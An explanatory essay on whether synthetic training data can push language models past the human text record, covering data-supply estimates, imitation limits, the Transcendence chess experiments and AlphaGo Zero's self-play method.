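# Can synthetic data take language models beyond human-generated text?

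## What would it mean to go beyond human-generated text?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and for years nearly all of that writing came from people, in forms such as web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code. Developers now add synthetic data, which is training data that a model or other program produced. The question is whether synthetic data can take a model beyond the human record, meaning all the human-written text that developers could use for training, or whether it only rearranges that record.

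The question is pressing partly because the supply of human text is finite and the largest training runs use a growing part of it. There is also a precedent in games, where programs that learned by playing against themselves came to play chess and Go better than any person. It is unclear whether language is similar enough to these games for the same approach to work.

### How a language model is trained

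A model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, averaging about 0.8 words in English. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next in the document. For example, if the document says "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the same text would get a slightly smaller penalty next time. This is repeated over trillions of tokens in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which produces a base model.

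A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore usually train it further on examples of good replies, some written by people and some by models. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. This further training uses the same learning rule as before, so the model still improves by matching text that a person or another model supplied.

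In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The developer needs a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an output is right, but nobody has to supply example answers. The rules of chess are a verifier because they determine who won. So is a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. A test suite checks computer code by running it, and another language model can grade an essay.

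These verifiers are not equally trustworthy. A proof checker should accept no invalid proof, but a test suite can pass a program that fails on untested cases, and a grading model makes mistakes. Even with an accurate verifier, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if every attempt at a task fails, because every score is zero.

### Where the content of synthetic data comes from

Text is called "synthetic" because of how it was produced, but for this question the source of its content matters more. Synthetic text can be divided into four kinds by that source.

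One kind of synthetic data is human text rewritten by a model, which might restate a web page more clearly or as questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports experiments in which a small model was trained on 10 billion tokens of filtered web text together with rephrasings of the same text, while a comparison model was trained on the original text twice. This holds constant what the paper calls "source knowledge". The rephrasings may be better training material, but they contain no facts that were missing from the original pages, except any that the rephrasing model adds.

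A developer can also ask a model to write something and keep whatever it produces. The content then comes from the model's parameters, and so indirectly from the text it was trained on. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote textbook chapters of about 450 tokens each, often with exercises. It used human web pages as seeds, so the content didn't come only from its parameters.

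Text that a model generates freely may not represent how people write. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared real conversations between children and caregivers with dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. The vocabulary matched fairly well, but the sentence structure did not. Fragments without a predicate made up 31 to 46 percent of utterances in the real conversations and under 5 percent in the synthetic ones, except where the imagined child was two years old. People trail off and interrupt each other, while GPT-4 mostly wrote in full sentences. When models train repeatedly on the unfiltered output of earlier models, losses like this can build up into model collapse.

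Checked answers are a third kind. A model produces many candidate answers, a verifier rejects the bad ones, and the rest become training data. The verifier adds information about which answers are right, which may not appear anywhere in the human record. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, saw the most promise for synthetic data in fields where checking is relatively easy, such as mathematics, programming and games. They were less sure it would help with natural language in general.

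Finally, programs and simulators can produce data without a language model, such as games from a chess engine, sums from a calculator, or the paths of simulated planets. The content comes from rules that somebody programmed and the computation that works out their consequences.

Real datasets mix these kinds, and their labels can mislead. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a pretraining corpus made entirely of synthetic text but built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The label "fully synthetic" accurately describes SYNTH's wording but is a poor guide to where its facts came from.

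### Five senses of "beyond"

Suppose the only text humans have written is the ledgers of one grain warehouse, kept by a few clerks. Each page totals the day's deliveries, and each clerk occasionally makes a mistake. A developer trains a model on these ledgers.

A language model can easily go beyond human-generated text in volume, because it can keep generating new text until there may be more of it than people wrote. But the amount of text doesn't show whether any of it is good.

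Now suppose one clerk forgets to carry and another misreads sevens. They make mistakes in different places, so a model trained on all the pages might add more accurately than the best of the clerks who wrote them. This could happen even if each sum the model gets right is one that some clerk could also have got right.

Working out that 48,217 + 9,386 = 57,603 produces a result that probably nobody had written down before. The result is trivial, but a proof of an open conjecture is new in the same way. It follows from premises that people already had, but nobody had derived it.

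An ability counts as new to a model if the base model lacked it. Suppose the ledgers contain no number longer than five digits, and the base model fails at twenty-digit sums however often it tries. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, with a calculator as verifier, starting from six-digit sums and working up. If the model ends up adding twenty-digit numbers reliably, it has gained a new ability, though people have long been able to do the same. Conversely, a base model might find a result unknown to anyone in one attempt out of a thousand. The result would be new, but the model arguably already had the ability to find it.

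Reasoning alone cannot derive contingent information, meaning facts about the particular world that produced the data. For example, a warehouse's ledgers record the sacks that came in and perhaps those that went out, but not losses to rats, so somebody has to count the sacks to know how many are there tonight. Villalobos and colleagues make the same point about real models. They expect that models will probably need to learn from the world, through messages from users, sensory observations or the results of experiments, if they are to surpass human knowledge about it.

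The answer can therefore be yes for volume and no for unrecorded facts, while the three other senses are open to argument. Evidence for one sense is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, outperforming every clerk at addition does not show that a model can supply unrecorded facts.

### How large is the human record?

In June 2024, Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The interval is so wide because of how Epoch AI made the estimate.

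The estimate of text on the indexed web starts from the size of Google's index, put at 250 billion pages, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each quantity gives a median of 510 trillion.

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes adjustments for quality and repetition. Much of the web is of little use for training, and earlier filtering experiments suggest that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. But a model can benefit from reading the same text more than once, which is estimated to multiply the stock by three to five. Because the 300 trillion counts these repeated readings, the amount of distinct usable text is smaller.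 Applying the filter to the median estimate of the raw stock gives roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

As a cross-check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text internet users upload and added it up over the years. That gave about 3,100 trillion tokens, including material on closed platforms and in messaging apps. Privacy and legal constraints put most of this text out of reach, and adding the private text would still delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

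For the demand side they averaged two forecasts. One extends the past growth of training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from computing power. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens needs C = 6ND operations. The most efficient use of a given amount of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N. Substituting for N gives

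D = √(20C / 6).

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would then need about 400 trillion tokens, close to the whole effective stock that the paper projected for 2028, when it expected runs of that size. Its median date for full use of the stock is also 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train smaller models on more data than this formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. This practice would bring the date forward to 2027 if moderate and to 2025 if extreme.

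Any such date calls for some caution, because Epoch AI has revised its own before. In 2022 it forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Its later study counted well-filtered web text as high quality and allowed for training on the same text more than once, which moved the date four years later. A shortage also would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep the dataset fixed and enlarge the model, and Epoch AI estimates that this could make use of up to 100 times more computation before gains level off. Hiring writers is less promising, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

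More recent figures from Epoch AI's tracker of dataset sizes show language datasets growing 3.7-fold a year, faster than the study assumed, which would bring the forecast date closer. The web also contains more AI-written text than it used to. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) applied a detector to English-language pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training datasets. In July 2026, 10 percent of sampled pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of those published since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The detector also flagged about 1 percent of .com pages collected in 2021, a rough measure of its false alarms. Anyone who repeated Epoch AI's page count today would count some machine text as human, though an error of a tenth is small compared with the uncertainty already in the estimate.

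Human-written tasks, like human-written text, are in limited supply. DePue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that reinforcement learning gave developers a new source of training data, the math and coding tasks with checkable answers that people had put online, and that developers are now running short of hard ones.

### How much synthetic data do current models use?

Bunzeck and Padovani write that virtually all frontier models now train on synthetic data. Developers of the leading models confirm that they use it but disclose very little about how much.

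European law requires a public summary of training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources it must cover. But Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers must state on the official template only whether they used a source, not how much of it. The largest size category for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would include both a model trained on 12 trillion tokens and one trained on 200 trillion. The summaries therefore cannot settle whether demand has followed Epoch AI's forecast.

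OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places the model in that template's top category for text and names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for it. It adds that specialised models produced examples for domains, languages and tasks where training data is scarce, but it does not give the proportion of synthetic data. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix that includes synthetic data.

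The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from a smaller developer, gives figures. It describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the mix, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it. If all of that text was included, it made up about two-fifths of the mix. Roughly 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from rephrasing web pages, about a trillion were multilingual text, and some 800 billion were code.

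## Does imitating people limit a model to human ability?

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. In one experiment, models trained only on the games of weak chess players played much better than those players. Matching a crowd of people is different from matching any one of them. But some prominent researchers hold the intuitive view that a language model trained to match human writing, or synthetic text derived from it, can at best equal the people who wrote it, and one of these researchers has raised more than a billion dollars to build something else.

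### The case for a limit

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can make a model competent at many human tasks but probably cannot, on its own, make it superhuman at the important ones. Silver led the research behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning.

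One of their reasons is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so existing text cannot contain them. This is true almost by definition, but it does little to show that imitating people limits a model to human ability, because a new theorem can still follow from premises in that text.

Training after pretraining can also limit a model to human ability. People often judge a model's replies, and the algorithm reinforces the ones they prefer. The judges decide whether an answer looks good without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it, so the model cannot discover a strategy that they underrate. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) illustrates this with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. The experts commenting on the game were sure it was a mistake, but it proved to be a key to winning.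 Human raters might have marked it down. Silver and Sutton would replace such judgements with "grounded" rewards, which are based on an answer's consequences. For example, people would score a cake recipe after eating the cake.

Silver and Sutton's broadest argument is that a model inherits people's ways of thinking along with their knowledge. They suggest that a model trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas. Without similar contact with the world, they write, a model becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Silver gave a simpler version of the argument in 2026, saying that a model trained on texts by people who believe the Earth is flat would keep that belief unless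 it could test it.

These arguments don't all support the same remedy. Silver and Sutton's own example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof never observed anything outside the checker, so its success suggests that a verifier may be enough in mathematics. But a proof checker can't supply contingent facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

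Silver and Sutton also doubt that synthetic data from any fixed procedure would help for long, because an improving model would soon outgrow it. Sutton and Khurram Javed have since called synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### What Silver's company is building

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that Silver has described its aim as a superintelligence that learns endlessly and "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn. This was the largest seed round, or first major funding round, that any European company had raised.

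Sequoia Capital, an investor, describes the method as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. That is stricter than the 2025 essay, which counts AlphaProof as a success even though it started from human proofs. Silver's reason for avoiding human data seems to be partly scientific. Physics World quotes him telling an audience in Heidelberg that giving a system the knowledge humans already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

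Ineffable Intelligence has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power but had no product as of June, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. The company is a bet on Silver's view and has not yet produced evidence for it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at Google DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to advance much further.

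### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that a model's training task is not limited to human ability, because predicting a person is harder than being one. Someone can make an arithmetic mistake without understanding it, but an observer has to know how that person does arithmetic, and where they tend to go wrong, to predict which mistake they will make.

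Writers also know things that their readers must work out. Suppose someone multiplies 83 by 97 and writes "8,051 = 83 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that has read as far as the equals sign has to find the factors of 8,051. A scientist who writes up an experiment has already seen the results, while a model has to predict them from the method. Training therefore keeps rewarding better predictions even after a model has surpassed everyone who wrote the text.

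This argument is about what training rewards, which a model may never achieve. Yudkowsky gives the example of web pages that list hashes, each followed by the text it was computed from. A hash is a short code produced by a function that is easy to run but deliberately very hard to reverse. A perfect predictor would recover the text from the hash. Training would reward a model for doing this, but there is no reason to expect a model to learn how. Yudkowsky acknowledged that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was still less intelligent than people in many ways.

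Silver's flat-Earth library tests how far the argument reaches. Suppose its authors all believe the Earth is flat, but their almanacs record the angle of the noon sun in many cities. On a day when the sun is directly overhead in one city, it is 7.2 degrees from the vertical in a city 800 kilometres to the north. A flat Earth could explain this if the sun were about 6,300 kilometres up. But 5,600 kilometres north of the first city, the angle would be about 41 degrees on that flat Earth and about 50 on a round one. A model that used the geometry of a sphere would therefore predict the recorded angles better than the authors' own theory does. It would probably still say the Earth is flat if asked, because that is what these authors write.

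Training might not find the geometry. Suppose one token in a million records such an angle, and the right geometry raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.1 to 0.74. The penalty on that token falls by about 2, so the average penalty falls by only 0.000002. Learning grammar would reduce the average penalty much more, and the model could get the angles right by memorising the almanacs. If the people who wrote the text never measured angles in distant cities, the text may contain no evidence that favours a round Earth. In that case Silver is right, and somebody has to go and measure them.

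### Why averaging can beat the best expert

Yudkowsky's argument leaves open whether any model trained purely by imitation has surpassed the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence*. They define transcendence as a model performing better than every "expert" who produced its training data. An expert here is any source of that data, and may be bad at the task.

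In their setting there are k experts, and one of them, picked at random, answers each question in the training data. A reward scores each answer, and R stands for the average reward over a set of test questions. If fᵢ is the i-th expert and f is the model, then the model transcends when

R(f) > max R(fᵢ),

where the maximum is over all the experts.

A model cannot do this if it draws its answers with exactly the probabilities it has learned. The way to minimise the training penalty is to give each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. The model's expected reward is then also an average:

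R(f) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ max R(fᵢ).

For example, if three chess players find the right move in 30, 40 and 50 percent of positions, the model finds it in 40 percent. This proof assumes unlimited data and perfect learning, so a better algorithm or a bigger dataset would not change the result.

Temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answers, can get round this limit. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most probable answer.

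Suppose players in a certain position find the right move 40 percent of the time and otherwise make one of six errors, each 10 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares these probabilities. The right move gets 0.16 and each error gets 0.01, so the model plays the right move with probability 0.16 / 0.22, or about 73 percent. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the right move, though no player in the data does so even half the time.

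Now change only the errors, so that the other 60 percent of players all make the same one. Lowering the temperature makes the model worse:

| Temperature | Right move, if errors are spread over six moves | Right move, if 60% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues compare low temperature to a majority vote, though the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. One of their proofs covers experts who each know one subject perfectly and guess at random in the others. With five such experts and ten possible answers, only one expert knows the answer and the other four guess, so the correct answer gets a probability of 0.28 and each wrong one gets 0.08. At a temperature near zero, the model is right every time.

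That result depends on the people who don't know the answer guessing at random. If the four who didn't know had all read the same misleading textbook, they would outvote the one who did. Averaging removes individual slips, such as the warehouse clerks' different misreadings, but keeps mistakes that most people share, such as the flat-Earth library's claims about the Earth's shape. It would also suppress a brilliant move that almost nobody plays. A model that imitated human Go players at low temperature would be even less likely than the players themselves to play AlphaGo's move 37.

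### The chess experiment

To test this in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on written records of human chess games. The games came from Lichess, a free chess website with about a billion games from January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the records one character at a time, without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

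The models also had to infer where the pieces stood from the list of moves alone, whereas the people in these games could see the board. This is a modest real-world example of Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The models still learned to play, and their internal states tended to group positions by who was winning.

Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games between players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. That is a large gain for the model trained on the weakest players, since by the usual formula a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 percent of the points. But 1500 is not a high rating, since Lichess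 gives it to every new player. AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and its own games, plays far better than any person.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and compared each move it made with 100 alternatives drawn at a temperature of 1. Low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and the blunders seem to happen in these positions. In one of them, the queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. As the temperature falls, the model settles on a safe move that takes a pawn and gives check.

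The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions common enough to compare, these players' moves varied less than those in the datasets with lower rating limits. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player is not just a noisier version of a 2000 player. This fits the theory, because the weaker players may all miss something that the stronger ones see.

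But the experiment included only three models, and it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Both successful models ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as a model of this size can play without seeing the board, whatever games it learns from. If so, a model whose data already reached 1500 would have had no room to improve. Training larger models on the same games would help to tell the two explanations apart.

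The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also gave several language models questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answers improved at lower temperatures. But they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so this shows only that low temperature helps. They think the chess result shows that errors were removed, and is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

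### Other ways to outperform one's sources

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, calls this averaging "skill denoising" and describes two more ways a model can surpass its sources. The experiments use simulated experts who each know only part of an invented network of facts. Models trained on what these experts write can outperform them, and diversity among the experts helps.

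"Skill selection" depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Imagine a heart specialist who answers 90 percent of heart questions correctly but only 30 percent of skin questions, and a skin specialist with the opposite scores. Each would get 60 percent on an exam divided equally between the two subjects. If each specialist wrote nine-tenths of the text in their own field, a model trained on that text would get 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 percent in both, without needing a low temperature. The proof that plain sampling cannot beat the best expert doesn't apply, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

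In "skill generalisation", a model combines facts from different authors to answer a question that none of them could answer. Suppose one author records that a certain chemist was born in Ostrava, and another, who has never heard of the chemist, records that Ostrava lies on the river Oder. A model that has learned both facts may be able to name a river in the chemist's birthplace. A vote among the authors would not produce this answer, since neither knows it. But it follows from facts already in the training data, and a person who had read both authors could work it out too.

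## How did chess and Go programs get beyond human play?

Chess programs surpassed people without learning from their own games. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by combining fast search with human-designed methods of judging positions. In Go, the programs that surpassed people learned partly or entirely from games they played against themselves, and a program that learned chess through self-play later beat a leading conventional chess engine. These self-play games are the clearest example of synthetic data taking a program beyond human play. Models trained only on human chess games have reached just an ordinary human rating.

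In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. No program can work through every possible game, so programs have to judge unfinished positions.

### From human games to none

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used a "policy network" to suggest moves and a "value network" to evaluate positions. The policy network first learned to predict human moves in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, and then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. The value network learned from self-play games. This version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger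 one beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules and a single neural network that both suggested moves and evaluated positions. The network's parameters were initially random, so its first games were random too.

### How self-play training works

The network takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the game's result for the player whose turn it is. The estimate v ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

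Before playing a move, the program runs a tree search, which looks ahead by trying sequences of moves. Each trial starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that earlier trials reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with the moves to which the network gave high probabilities and keeps returning to those that lead to good positions. When a trial reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

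AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 trials for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The share of trials that began with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the first move allows a reply that captures several stones. The network's initial probabilities may not reflect this danger, but its estimates for the first move fall once the search reaches the positions after that reply. The search might spend 320 trials on the first move, 1,120 on the second and 160 on the third, so π would be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

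The program uses π to choose its move, searches again for the other player, and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position in the game becomes a training example, along with its π and z. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the possible moves a.

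The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term works like a language model's training penalty for each token, except that the target comes from the search instead of a person's writing. In the example above, it is about 1.18, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched π. The last term discourages very large parameters, and its coefficient c is only 0.0001.

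The updated network then plays more games. AlphaGo Zero's best version so far generated 25,000 games at a time. A new version replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games. To keep the games varied, the program added noise to the network's suggestions and chose each game's first 30 moves at random, in proportion to π.

### Why the new data are better than the network that made them

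If AlphaGo Zero had trained on moves drawn directly from its own network, the targets would on average have matched what the network already produced, so training would not have systematically changed its moves. The improvement had to come from the search and the results of the games.

Search makes the program much stronger. After training, the network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75 percent of games. By the same formula, the network without search would beat the network with search about once in 200,000 games.

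Search helps partly because positions later in the game are usually easier to judge, and some trials reach the end, where the rules determine the exact result. Averaging many estimates also cancels some of their errors. Training then teaches the network to immediately suggest moves that previously took 1,600 trials to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

At first the network's estimates are meaningless, so search can add little. But the network can learn to judge positions near the end of a game from the results alone. Search can then use those estimates to find good moves slightly earlier in the game, and the network presumably learns to judge positions closer and closer to the opening.

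The game results also tie the network's estimates to the rules. Without these results, the search would average the network's own estimates and the network would learn from the average, so an error could persist indefinitely. A single result is noisy, because a player can lose from a winning position, but much of this noise cancels over many games. The network learns to estimate how a position turns out when the program plays both sides, which may differ from how it would turn out against a different opponent.

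### How strong the programs became

AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, about eight games a second. They rated it against earlier versions:

| Program | Started from human games? | Rating |
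|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

No human Go player has ever had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. People lose essentially every game against the strongest programs, so ratings above that have to come from games between programs. AlphaGo Zero's only inputs were the rules and random numbers, so it is puzzling where its skill came from.

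AlphaGo Master used the same kind of self-play training as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online and lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. The loss doesn't prove that starting from human games hurt Master, because Master also relied on human-designed features. Master's record against professionals is more relevant to language models, nearly all of which start from human text. It shows that a program that begins by imitating people can go far beyond them if its later training signal comes from something other than human examples.

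For a more direct comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games from KGS. It correctly predicted 54.3 percent of moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0 percent for the three-day self-play network and 51.3 percent for the 40-day one. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. A network that predicts human moves well has to predict the bad ones too. The KGS games were played by amateurs, so a network trained on professional games might have played better, but it would still have had to predict the professionals' mistakes.

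The self-play networks were also better at predicting the winners of the professional games, according to the paper's data, although its text states the reverse. The network trained by self-play for three days had a mean squared error of 0.177, against 0.207 for the one trained on human games. The self-play network had apparently learned more about which positions are good, even in games between people, but it was worse at predicting people's moves.

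In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, allowed for draws, no longer used the fact that a Go board can be rotated or reflected, and updated one network continuously, without the test matches. In 100 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, the leading shogi program, and 60 of 100 against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

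AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 chips generating games. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. In play, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage must have come from choosing and judging positions better.

The same method worked for all three games, but AlphaZero trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

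### Knowledge that people lacked

A program could beat people purely by calculating faster, without any knowledge that they lack. Much of what these programs learned was also already known to human players. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, though it eventually preferred previously unknown variations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of AlphaZero's internal representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts, although it was trained without any human games.

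Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee suggests that search also contributed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Training on human games would have pushed AlphaGo away from the move, but its search can still choose an unlikely move if it rates the resulting positions highly enough.

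Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked systematically for knowledge that AlphaZero has and human players lack. AlphaZero's network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the space of those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for the simplest direction along which every position in the preferred line scored at least as high as its counterparts in the others.

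This procedure can also pick up concepts that are familiar or useless. To test usefulness, Schut and colleagues trained another AI system that lacked the concept on examples of it, then checked whether the system played positions involving the concept better. To test novelty, they checked whether the concept contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from games between human grandmasters.

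In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack an exposed king. Most players would capture with a rook and press the attack, but AlphaZero retreats the queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions like this, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more. All four improved. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Their scores also depended on matching AlphaZero's moves, so the players may have partly learned what kind of move it tends to play. But their comments suggested they understood the plans behind its moves, which often combined known ideas in ways that went against traditional principles.

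Evidence from Go covers many more people. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of players' moves to be fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Shin and colleagues compared Korean players who had access to such a program with others who were in the army and did not. The players in the army showed no significant improvement. This makes it likely that the programs caused the change, and that even experienced players could still learn something about Go from them.

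### What games supply

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero depended on four features of board games. Other fields have them to varying degrees:

| Feature of games | Mathematics | Programming | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules that simulate every consequence | Yes, in formal proofs | Partly | No |
| A result that nobody can dispute | Yes, for a complete formal proof | Partly | Rarely |
| An opponent of matching strength | Not built in | Not built in | Not built in |
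| Cheap play | Usually | Usually, for small programs | Cheap to write, expensive to judge |

Exact rules make search reliable because every position it reaches could occur in a real game. A proof checker makes search reliable in formal mathematics by working out exactly what remains to be proved after each step. Running a program shows what it does with one input, but not with every input, and many programs also depend on users or other machines. No set of rules determines how a person will respond to a letter or what will happen to someone who follows advice. A language model can guess these outcomes, but errors in its guesses will also affect any search that uses them.

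A finished game of Go always has a winner, so even two random players produce something to learn from. Human scoring rules don't always give a clear result if play stops before the boundaries are settled, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a version written for computers. Attempts at mathematics, programming and writing can be harder to learn from. A proof checker can confirm a correct proof, but a thousand failed attempts may reveal nothing about whether the statement is true. A faulty program can pass its tests, and two careful readers can disagree about which of two essays is better.

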